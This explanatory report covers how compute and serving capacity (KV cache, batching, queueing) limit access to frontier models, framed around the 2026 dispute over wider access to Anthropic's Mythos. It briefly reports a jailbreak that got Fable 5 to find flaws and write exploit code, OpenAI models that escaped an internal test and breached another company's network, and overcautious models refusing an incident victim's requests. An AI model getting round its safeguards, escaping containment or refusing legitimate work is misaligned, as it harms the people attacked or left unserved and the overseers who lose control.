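# Serving Capacity and Access to Frontier AI Models: How Compute Limits Shape Which Customers a Lab Can Support

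## What serving capacity is and how customers use it up

Serving capacity is the amount of work an AI provider can deliver to its customers at a stated speed and reliability. Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A provider's fleet is all the accelerators it can use. Every request takes some of the fleet's time and occupies some of its memory until the answer is finished. Because the fleet is finite, customers compete for it, usually without noticing.

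Suppose a lab serves one of its models to 50 organisations from a fixed fleet, and 70 more apply. The White House and Anthropic disagreed over roughly this case in April 2026, when Anthropic wanted to widen access to Mythos, its restricted model with strong cyber abilities. The number of organisations is a poor guide to whether the lab can admit the 70 applicants without making the service worse for the first 50. The lab would need to know how much each newcomer will use the model and at what hours, how long the documents are, and how slow an answer everyone will tolerate.

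Only part of a lab's compute, the computing power of its chips, goes to customers. Training builds a model, and for a frontier model it can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it uses compute for every request. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, says that as a rule of thumb, if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. Heim prefers to distinguish R&D compute, which includes chips for testing ideas as well as for big training runs, from serving compute, which provides a lab's serving capacity.

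### One request, from prompt to answer

A model must be loaded into accelerator memory before it can answer requests, and each loaded copy is called a replica. A small model may fit on a single accelerator, while a large one may span eight or more (Zhu, 2026, *Spot Markets for AI Inference*). A request reaches the replica as tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, each about as long as a short word.

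The replica first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. For every token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, a "key" and a "value", which the model uses to refer back to that token when it processes later ones. The replica stores them in the key-value cache. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and ends when the replica produces the first token of the answer.

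The model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. For each token, the chip has to read all of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the request's entire cache from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each has 140 gigabytes (GB) of weights to read per token. Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that with a single request, the chip uses each weight once per token and its arithmetic units then sit idle, waiting for memory.

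Users experience the two phases as separate delays. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform and found that the wait for the first token depended mainly on the length of the prompt, while the total time depended mainly on the length of the answer. Writing the answer took most of the time, even though the average request had about 5,850 tokens of prompt and only 410 of answer.

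The cache grows with every token read or written. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel units within a layer that look back over the text. Meta's openly released Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, at 2 bytes per number. That makes 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens then occupies about 1.3 GB and a 128,000-token document about 42 GB, which is more than half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator with 80 GB.

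### Batching, and what it costs each user

Fetching 140 GB of weights to produce one token for one person is a very inefficient use of a chip. Providers therefore have each replica process many requests together in a batch, so that one pass over the weights adds one token to every answer. Requests can join and leave the batch at each step.

Zhu models the time for one decode step as a fixed part, which is the time to read the weights, plus a part that grows with the batch. The growing part is mostly the time to read each request's own cache, so a bigger batch slows every request in it. For a simulated large model on eight accelerators, Zhu sets the fixed part at 20 milliseconds and the growing part at 0.1 milliseconds per request.

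| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Speed for each user | Total output of the replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 ms | 50 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s |
| 32 | 23.2 ms | 43 tokens/s | 1,380 tokens/s |
| 133 | 33.3 ms | 30 tokens/s | 4,000 tokens/s |
| 256 | 45.6 ms | 22 tokens/s | 5,610 tokens/s |

The first few dozen concurrent requests add a lot of output while slowing each user only slightly. Going from 1 request to 32 slows each user by about 13% and multiplies the replica's output by almost 28. Going from 133 to 256 slows each user by another 27% and raises output by only 40%. A provider that has promised each user 30 tokens per second must stop at 133 requests, even though this replica has memory for 256. The same eight chips therefore have a capacity of 4,000 tokens per second at 133 requests or 5,610 at 256, so a capacity figure means little without the speed each user gets.

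Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out a simpler case, with short prompts and one chip, in which the caches are small enough to ignore. There a step takes as long as the slower of two jobs, reading the weights or doing the arithmetic, and the two take equal time at a batch of

b* = p × C / (2 × B),

where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the chip's arithmetic operations per second and B the bytes per second its memory can deliver. Below b*, an extra request slows nobody. Above it, every extra request slows the whole batch and the cost per token stops falling. With long prompts the free stretch disappears, because each newcomer brings a cache that the chip must read at every step, and Zhu's version is then the better guide.

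Both are idealised. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measurement on real hardware in which the cost fell 2.6-fold as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. Zhu's parameters would give a fivefold fall over the same range. The measurement used a different model and different chips, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it suggests that the formula may overstate the gains.

Memory determines the maximum batch size. Four H100s have 320 GB between them. The 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB, leaving 180 GB for caches, or somewhat less in practice because the serving software also needs working space. That is enough for about 137 conversations of 4,000 tokens or four documents of 128,000 tokens. One customer with a very long document therefore uses as much cache memory as about thirty customers with short conversations. Once the memory is full, the next request has to wait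 or go to another replica.

Model designers have worked hard to shrink the cache. Patel and Singh describe one technique that cuts it about tenfold compared with the original design. But labs do not disclose their proprietary models' specifications, so outsiders cannot calculate the cap for a model like Mythos as they can for Llama.

### Why one organisation is not a unit of load

The following example uses illustrative round numbers for two of the 70 applicants. At the first, one person asks the model ten questions a day, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, for a total of 15,000 tokens a day.

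The second organisation sets an agent to scan a large codebase overnight. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and runs tools, such as a file search, between calls. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model retains nothing between calls, so each call resends the whole history. If the agent makes 1,000 calls, each with 100,000 tokens of history, 1,000 new tokens and a 200-token reply, it uses about 101 million tokens, or some 6,700 times the first organisation's daily use.

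Those call sizes are realistic. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged their own use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median call had about 119,000 tokens of history, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output.

But the factor of 6,700 overstates the load. If a replica still holds the cache from the previous call, it can skip prefill for the history and process only the new tokens. In the TraceLab logs, 95.7% of input tokens came from cache, and providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for those. Counting only fresh input and output, the overnight scan uses 1.2 million tokens, or 80 times the person's use. The true load is between 80 and 6,700 times the person's, because the chip must still read the long cache from memory for every token it writes, and the cache takes up memory the whole time.

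A session's cache takes up memory even when the model isn't running. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) studied traffic from Microsoft's office software. The median session with its Deep Research agent made 13 model calls, against 3 for ordinary chat. If Microsoft had kept every session's cache for the whole session, the model would have been running for only 5.6% of that time. The rest would have been spent waiting for a tool or a person. They estimate that the cache of one session in the top 1% would exceed the memory of an entire H100. This estimate uses Llama 2's layout because Microsoft's production models are confidential.

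The provider can discard an idle cache and recompute it later if the session resumes. In the same study, discarding caches after one idle hour cut the peak memory needed from about 502 to 141 terabytes, while the share of calls that had to recompute their context rose only from 4.07% to 4.53%. So a lab has some room to fit in more agents through better software. But under a much tighter memory budget, discarding the least recently used caches forced 63% of calls to recompute.

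The lab also can't simply ask each applicant how much it will use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that an agent's task used on average 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Token use on the same problem could differ between runs by a factor of up to 30. All eight models underestimated their own token use when asked to predict it before starting.

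A few customers tend to send nearly all the requests. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests to one model on Alibaba's cloud. If demand from the 70 applicants were that concentrated, the lab's decision would really be about one or two of them. Demand is probably more even among invited security teams than among a cloud service's open customer base, but that is hardly reassuring because most of the teams would want the overnight scan.

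### Capacity spoils, and more of it arrives slowly

A provider cannot store an accelerator's idle hours and sell them the next day, and it has paid for the chip whether or not it is used. This matters more because demand rises and falls with people's waking and working hours. On one public marketplace whose figures Zhu uses, the busiest hour of the day carries 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. The swing was wider on an agent platform that the Chinese company Ant Group runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests there on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level.

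When a customer's work arrives therefore matters as well as its size. On the Ant Group platform, tasks started by people followed the working day, while tasks started by software were spread more evenly around the clock. The overnight scan may run largely on chips that would otherwise be idle, while the same scan at two in the afternoon would displace other customers' work. The chips may be less idle at night than this suggests, though. Utilisation, the share of the platform's GPU capacity in use, fell only from 74.8% during the day to 61.4% at night, a much smaller drop than in requests.

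A provider short of capacity for one model can take accelerators from another, leaving less capacity for the other model's customers. In Zhu's simulation, loading a large model's weights takes five minutes. Expanding the fleet takes longer because, according to Heim, suppliers cannot increase production quickly: the chipmaker TSMC will not build a factory without customers to fill it, the few firms able to make memory at scale have no factory space left, and makers of gas turbines for data-centre power have had a decade of flat sales and did not plan for a boom. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency analysis in which the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind AI chips need, began in 2025 and is expected to last until at least the end of 2027.

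So a lab has to commit to chips long before it knows how many customers it will have. It may have to turn customers away or slow their service if it orders too few, or pay for hours nobody uses if it orders too many. Heim thinks no lab can forecast demand well enough to avoid both problems.

### Rate limits, service tiers and reserved capacity

With the fleet fixed in the short run, a provider manages the demand. It has three main instruments.

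A rate limit is a cap on how much one customer may use in a set period. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and each cap covers all of an organisation's people and agents together. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* described the figures as maximum usage, with no guaranteed minimum. An organisation can therefore stay well within its limits and still get slow answers when the service is busy.

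A service tier is a class of service with its own price and promised speed or priority. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) notes that most large providers sell two or three. These are usually a standard tier, a cheaper batch tier for work that can wait, and a priority tier whose requests go first when the fleet is busy. The French lab Mistral says in *Priority Tier* that its priority service depends on priority capacity being available for the requested model and region.

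Reserved capacity is capacity that a provider sets aside by contract for one customer, whether or not the customer uses it. It gives that customer the strongest protection of the three by taking capacity out of the pool that all the others share. If the reserved replicas sit idle overnight, those hours of capacity are lost unless the contract lets the provider lend them to other customers.

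## The 2026 dispute over access to Mythos and the views it brought out

In April 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government, was among the users of Mythos. Officials feared that the agency would get worse service if Anthropic put many more organisations on the same chips, and that someone would misuse the model. Most of what the public knows about their reasoning in April comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, whereas Anthropic replied openly.

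### The launch and the objection

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to selected customers, saying the model was "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple, got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, but David Sacks, a prominent critic of Anthropic and former White House AI and crypto czar, said people should "take this seriously".

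On the day of the announcement, a small group of users in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. Bloomberg News revealed the breach later that month, and Anthropic said it was investigating, according to an AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. At the end of April, it was still unclear how the users had gotten in.

By then Anthropic had proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. On Wednesday 29 April the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House opposed the plan. An administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg anonymously, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were concerned about potential misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations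 without degrading the government's own use. Security seems to have been the greater concern, since Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* gives it as the reason for the objection and puts the compute worry in brackets.

Anthropic at first declined to comment. A spokesperson then sent Axios a statement, quoted in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, that "Compute is not a constraint". The spokesperson also said the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". Neither the officials nor the spokesperson gave figures for the size of the fleet, the expected load or the speed users were getting.

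Accounts differ on how hard the White House pushed. The official cited by Bloomberg said the White House opposed expanding access, while Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the AI newsletter issue *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that it had "ordered" Anthropic not to expand. He doubted that the White House had any legal standing to do so, but added that Anthropic honoured the refusal and would have been unwise to test it.

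### Expansion, shutdown and return

On 2 June, less than five weeks after the objection became public, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of collaboration beforehand with existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic made access conditional on security requirements, and its announcement does not mention chips.

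A week later, on 9 June, the company released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

The government stepped in again three days later. In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign person anywhere access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report, News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

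Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, and others doubted that it applied to models that customers use remotely without receiving a copy (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Ten days earlier, the president had issued an executive order under which labs and the government would cooperate voluntarily on frontier releases (Mayer Brown, 2026).

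On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed in a post on X (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored service the next day.

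With the controls gone, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to add a Mythos customer, but it kept consulting the government. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with officials on access for the wider group of domestic and international partners. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Glasswing was growing "alongside US government partners". That month Anthropic also built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, but direct access has stayed limited. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it kept the model to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to the product page for its successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

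### Whether officials cited capacity in June

| Date | Who spoke | Reason given | Capacity cited? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Anonymous officials | Misuse; worse service for government users | Yes | The Next Web |
| 12 June | Lutnick, by letter | Possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern | No | Dawn |
| 26 June | Lutnick, by letter | "Diversion risks", for which safeguards were now in place | No | Axios |
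| 27 June | Benno Kass, Commerce Department spokesman | US leadership in AI, and security | No | Bloomberg |
| 30 June | Lutnick, on X | "Alignment" of Fable with US interests | No | Fortune |

The reasons reported in June were all about who might get hold of the models and what those people might do with them, not about capacity.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lutnick did not explain any of this in the letter of 12 June, so Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) had to set out the company's own understanding of the concern. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some of its rivals', and found that they could do the same things. The administration said the company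 had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

These statements don't mention capacity, but that is only weak evidence that officials had stopped worrying about it. Export-control law deals with who may receive a technology, and a supplier's shortage of chips is not a ground for refusing a licence to foreigners. An official who still feared for the NSA's service would have had no reason to say so in either letter. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), the Bloomberg story that also quotes Kass, reports that Lutnick addressed the second letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer. But nothing that reporters quoted from the letter is about compute.

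Compute does come up once. When the controls ended, Anthropic's promises included "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". Agencies may have asked for assured capacity, and Anthropic must have thought it had some to give. But it did not state an amount, and testing a model is different from using it for the NSA's daily work.

The expansion of 2 June is better evidence. Officials worked with Anthropic on adding 150 organisations, which is hard to explain if they still believed in late May that 70 more would slow the government down. Anthropic may have found more capacity or shown them its figures, or capacity may never have mattered much to them compared with the risk of misuse. It is not clear from the public record which explanation is right. The 150 did not all start at once, because each had to pass the security requirements first. Wingrove and Metz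 put the number of firms with access in early June at about 200.

### The officials' case: protect the government's service

No official has argued the capacity point at length under their own name, though Sacks comes closest. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to produce usable capacity. It is unclear how much say Sacks still had. The Decoder describes him as an AI adviser, but Fortune had referred to his job as czar in the past tense two weeks earlier, and the New York Times soon reported that chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken over the czar's duties.

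Much of the argument rests on limited serving capacity. Agencies were already using Mythos for security work. The plan would have more than doubled the number of organisations sharing it, and Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* points out that the extra compute Anthropic had contracted for was still being assembled. The new organisations would also have been heavy users, since they wanted Mythos for scanning large codebases. Anthropic wrote in June that every Glasswing member had begun using it "at large scale" within weeks.

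On this view, too little caution would do more harm than too much. Excessive caution would make 70 companies wait a few months for a tool they had never had. With too little, an intelligence agency might find the model slow or unavailable in the middle of an incident and be unable to buy an equivalent elsewhere.

The comparison with rivals is the weakest part of the officials' argument. A lab with fewer chips than OpenAI or Google might still have plenty of room for 120 organisations on one model, because capacity depends on how many chips it assigns to that model and how heavily the customers use them. Officials were well placed to know whether service was suffering, because their own agencies were customers, but the press reports describe a fear of slower service and cite no agency that had experienced it. No official explained why the government could not reserve capacity for itself and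 leave Anthropic free to offer the rest to others.

### Anthropic's case: chips are not what limits access

"Compute is not a constraint" could mean two things. Anthropic may have had idle capacity on the chips already running Mythos, or it may have been ready to move chips over from its other models. In the second case, Mythos users would have noticed no change, but customers of the other models would have had less capacity. Both readings fit what the company did next.

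Anthropic says it limits access because of the danger of misuse. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, but that it could not offer these to everyone until it had safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It added that, as far as it knew, no developer had such safeguards yet.

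The release of Fable 5 gives this some support. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If Anthropic could consider a launch on that scale in June, a shortage of chips probably wasn't what limited access to 50 organisations in April. The inference is loose, because Mythos Preview was an earlier model that may have taken more computing to run. Anthropic also rationed Fable by requiring subscribers on most plans to pay for it with separate usage credits after 7 July.

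Anthropic also had a financial reason not to tell customers that it was short of computing capacity, because it was considering a fundraising round at a valuation of around $900 billion. The Next Web wrote that the round was partly meant to secure enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, which suggests that capacity was a constraint. The two claims are compatible, however, if Anthropic could serve 120 organisations with the chips it had and needed the money for the hundreds of thousands it hoped to serve later.

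The other half of the spokesperson's statement concerned the government's role. Anthropic did not claim the sole right to choose its customers. Even while protesting the order of 12 June, it said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided that the government acted through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. Anthropic objected that the order met none of those conditions and that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model.

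### The critics' case: officials should not pick the customers

The April objection also drew criticism from people with no stake in Anthropic's sales. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, thought this refusal did little harm but set a bad precedent. He argued that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders and the well connected. A company accused of breaking a written rule can read the rule and contest the finding, but Anthropic had only an expression of displeasure to respond to. Dean Ball, a policy writer and self-described classical liberal, said that releasing models only when the White House happens to agree is one of the worst systems available, and warned of what a government could do with that much leverage.

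Mowshowitz, who relays both arguments, is less hostile to government control and accepts that a review of the most powerful models before release is probably necessary sooner or later. Mowshowitz suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, as the obvious place for it, but objects to improvising a review. Mowshowitz also questions Chilson's concession that little harm was done. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to give key European firms access, and Anthropic wanted to agree, so the refusal may have left those firms less able to secure their systems.

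The White House had no clear legal power to get its way, but federal contracts gave it influence, according to Jessica Tillipman, who directs studies in government procurement law at George Washington University. AI companies that want federal business have to accept the government's terms on testing and cooperation, so officials can get much of the effect of a licensing law without passing one. Anthropic had more reason than most to avoid conflict, since the Pentagon had already declared it a supply-chain risk and the White House was looking for a way to bring its models back into government use.

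Critics of the refusal also argue that it weakens cyber defence, and most of the figures supporting this argument come from Anthropic. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about two months. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, an organisation that waits three months for access loses a large part of defenders' head start. When the government cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking it to lift the restrictions.

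Five U.S. senators (2026), including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration in August, citing a breach the month before. OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into another company's network, and the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American frontier models refused too many of its requests. Those refusals came from overcautious safeguards rather than a cap on customers or a lack of chips, but the senators expected "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on access to push companies abroad in the same way. They asked for public criteria, a right of reply for the companies affected, and an explanation of how the administration would avoid cutting off customers who posed no threat.

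The critics' position is complicated by Anthropic's statement that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Having 70 more organisations search for flaws could simply add to the backlog of unpatched ones. That worry is smaller for the organisations that Anthropic admitted in June, many of which maintain the code in question and can repair it themselves.

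The other is that somebody has to choose the customers as long as access is restricted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos. If officials had been kept out of the decision, it would have been left to one private company, which isn't bound by public criteria either. Chilson's point about insiders applies nearly as well to that arrangement, and it supports having published rules no matter who applies them.

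### Scarcity as the labs' own doing

A fourth view is that a lab is short of serving capacity because of its own choices about what to buy, how to divide its chips and what to charge. No prominent figure has argued for this view in the Mythos dispute, but it would change what the dispute is about.

Anthropic's earlier orders determined the size of its fleet in April 2026. The company also decided how to divide that fleet between training new models and serving customers, and how to divide the customers' share between Mythos and its cheaper models. Investors were offering enough money for it to consider a valuation of $900 billion, so it could have signed the deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom earlier. On this view, officials who asked whether the fleet could serve 70 more organisations were treating its capacity as fixed when Anthropic could change it. A better question might have been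 which other uses of compute the company was willing to cut.

The argument is partly about price, because a seller with too little supply can usually raise the price until demand fits. Anthropic instead lowered its price. For a million tokens, Mythos 5 costs $10 as input and $50 as output, which is under half of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. Someone who holds this view would say that a company creates its own excess demand when it halves its price and then has to limit customers' use.

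Another possible explanation for the price cut is that the newer model is cheaper to run. Anthropic also could not have used price to allocate access to Mythos, because it was choosing customers by their trustworthiness and by the damage an attack on them would do. A higher price would have excluded water companies and open-source maintainers before banks. Another difficulty for this view is the forecasting problem that Lennart Heim describes. Anthropic decided how much computing capacity to have before it knew that the NSA and hundreds of other organisations would want Mythos at the same time.

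### What divides them

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Anthropic and the officials disagree about how much spare capacity the fleet had in April. Settling this requires at least three numbers that neither has published: the capacity assigned to Mythos, the load 70 more security teams would put on it at the busiest hour, and the speed below which the NSA's work would suffer. Those who blame the labs' own choices would add a fourth, the amount of compute Anthropic could have moved from training or from other models within weeks. The critics' argument depends on how many more flaws would get fixed if more organisations could look for them.

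Figures on Anthropic's computing capacity would resolve only part of the dispute. Even if Anthropic had proved in April that it could serve 120 organisations with no loss of speed, officials could still have objected because of the risk of misuse. Chilson would have disliked an informal veto even if Anthropic had had no spare capacity.

The remaining disagreements are about values. Officials put an intelligence agency's uninterrupted service ahead of a power company's first scan, but someone concerned mainly with hospitals and water systems could reasonably reverse that order. People also disagree about how much risk of a leak to accept to give defenders a longer head start. And they disagree about who should decide: the company that owns the chips, officials acting case by case, or officials bound by rules written by Congress.

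## How many organisations a fixed fleet can serve, and at what quality

Every organisation that joins a fixed fleet uses some of its capacity, but the other organisations may not notice until the fleet is nearly full. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how full the Mythos fleet must have been in April 2026 for either side to be right.

Quality here mostly means speed. A busy replica gives the same answers as an idle one, but users wait longer for an answer to start and then receive it more slowly. The work can also get worse if the lab caps how much the model may do on each task to make room for new customers.

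### Peak utilisation

A fleet has to cope with its busiest hour, so the useful measure is peak utilisation:

peak utilisation = (sum of average demands × peak factor) ÷ capacity.

An organisation's average demand is the number of tokens per second it uses, averaged over a typical day. The peak factor is total demand in the busiest hour divided by average total demand. Capacity is the output the fleet can sustain while every user gets the promised speed.

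Zhu's figures imply a realistic peak factor of about 1.45. On the public marketplace where the busiest hour carries 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest, a fleet just big enough for the busiest hour would have an average utilisation of 69%, and 1 ÷ 0.69 is about 1.45. If the provider adds a 10% margin for forecasting errors, average utilisation falls to 63%. So a fleet can have nearly a third of its capacity idle on average and still have no room for another customer who works the same hours as everyone else.

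Suppose that 50 organisations with equal demand fill 40% of a fleet at peak. Each uses 0.8% of capacity in the busiest hour and about 0.55% on average. With 120 such organisations, peak utilisation is 96%. If the 70 added organisations each use half as much as the first 50, peak utilisation is 68%. If they use just as much but spread it evenly around the clock, as automated scans might, each adds 0.55% to the peak, and peak utilisation is about 79%.

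These numbers are illustrative because the real ones for Mythos are not public. But they show that 120 organisations could leave the same fleet almost full or almost a third empty, depending on who the newcomers are. Time zones also help spread the load, since the organisations admitted in June were in more than 15 countries.

### How delay grows as a server fills up

The simplest queueing model has one server, which handles requests one at a time in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random and take random amounts of time. The average response time, including the wait, is

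response time = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation),

where the service time is how long a request takes once the server starts on it. At 50% utilisation the average response takes twice the service time, and at 90% it takes ten times. Queues form even though the server can keep up on average, because requests sometimes arrive in clumps, and the server can't use its earlier idle time to clear them. The fuller the server, the longer each clump takes to clear. At 100% the queue grows without limit. *Vesta* (2026), which describes a scheduler for language models, uses this model as a first approximation for a single serving instance.

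In the example, the average response takes 1.67 service times with 50 organisations and 25 with 120, or 15 times as long. If the 70 newcomers each use half as much as the original 50, responses take only about 1.9 times as long. A lab that kept peak utilisation to 80% could serve 100 equal organisations, with responses taking three times as long as with 50. Adding another 20 would slow responses far more than adding the previous 50 did.

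Because response time rises steeply as utilisation nears 100%, small efficiency gains can also shorten it considerably. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) calculates that at 90% utilisation, cutting the service time by one millisecond cuts the average response time by about 100 milliseconds. With 120 organisations, software that needed 10% less work per request would lower utilisation from 96% to 86% and make responses almost four times faster.

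But the work per request can also increase. *Vesta* points out that a request takes longer when the replica has to rebuild the session's cache, which probably happens more often as more customers compete for the same memory. If rebuilding added only 5% to the average work per request, a fleet running at 96% of capacity would be overloaded.

Real services depart from the simple model in several ways, two of which make the delays worse. Requests vary more in length than the model assumes, and this lengthens the average wait by a factor of

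(1 + C²) ÷ 2,

where C is the standard deviation of service times divided by their mean. The simple model has C = 1. If a few huge codebase scans among many short questions raised C to 2, the average wait would be 2.5 times as long.

Traffic is also burstier than random arrivals. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) cites a 213-day record of requests to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in which the burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. I expect security teams' traffic to be burstier than most customers', since a newly disclosed flaw gives them all a reason to scan their code at the same time.

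### Why a large fleet copes better

The third departure is that a fleet has many servers, and it changes the result a great deal. A request has to wait only if all the servers are busy. For requests that share one queue, van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the average wait, measured in service times, as

average wait = P ÷ (s × (1 − utilisation)),

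where s is the number of servers and P is the probability that all of them are busy. At 96% utilisation the average wait is 24 service times with one server, 2.1 with ten and 0.15 with a hundred. If each of the hundred servers had its own separate queue, the wait would still be 24, because some servers would stand idle while requests piled up at others.

The spare capacity a fleet needs grows only with the square root of its load. Under one version of the rule that van Leeuwaarden and colleagues review, a load that would keep 100 servers busy needs about 10 spare servers (10%), while one that would keep 10,000 busy needs about 100 (1%).

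If the fleet in the example works like a hundred servers, responses take only about 15% longer with 120 organisations than with 50. But with 124 organisations the average wait is longer than the service time, and with 125 the fleet is full and the queue never clears.

The number of servers in a fleet depends on what counts as a server. In *FleetOpt*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) count every place in a replica's batch, so even a modest fleet has hundreds or thousands. They find that queueing delay is then negligible in normal operation, so they size fleets with a simple cap of 85% utilisation. In the example, that cap would admit 106 equal organisations. But they chose 85% to keep their calculations stable and did not derive it from what users will tolerate.

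An overloaded fleet gets less useful work done. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes the system that distributes AI requests for Meta's social media applications. It measures capacity by the rate of requests completed before they time out, because beyond a certain point more simultaneous requests only add delay and pressure on memory. A request that times out wastes the chip time it used, and it uses more if the customer sends it again.

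### Batching slows everyone before a queue forms

Counting each place in a batch as a separate server leaves out the fact that requests in the same batch slow each other down. Users can therefore get slower responses even when places are free and nobody is waiting.

Ramani and Tantawi, who work at IBM, derive how much. As in Zhu's model, a step with X requests in the batch takes

T = α + δX,

where α is the fixed time per step and δ the time that each request adds. If λ requests arrive per second and each needs N steps, then each stays for N × T seconds, and the average number present is X = λ × N × T. Substituting this into the first equation gives

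T = α ÷ (1 − λNδ).

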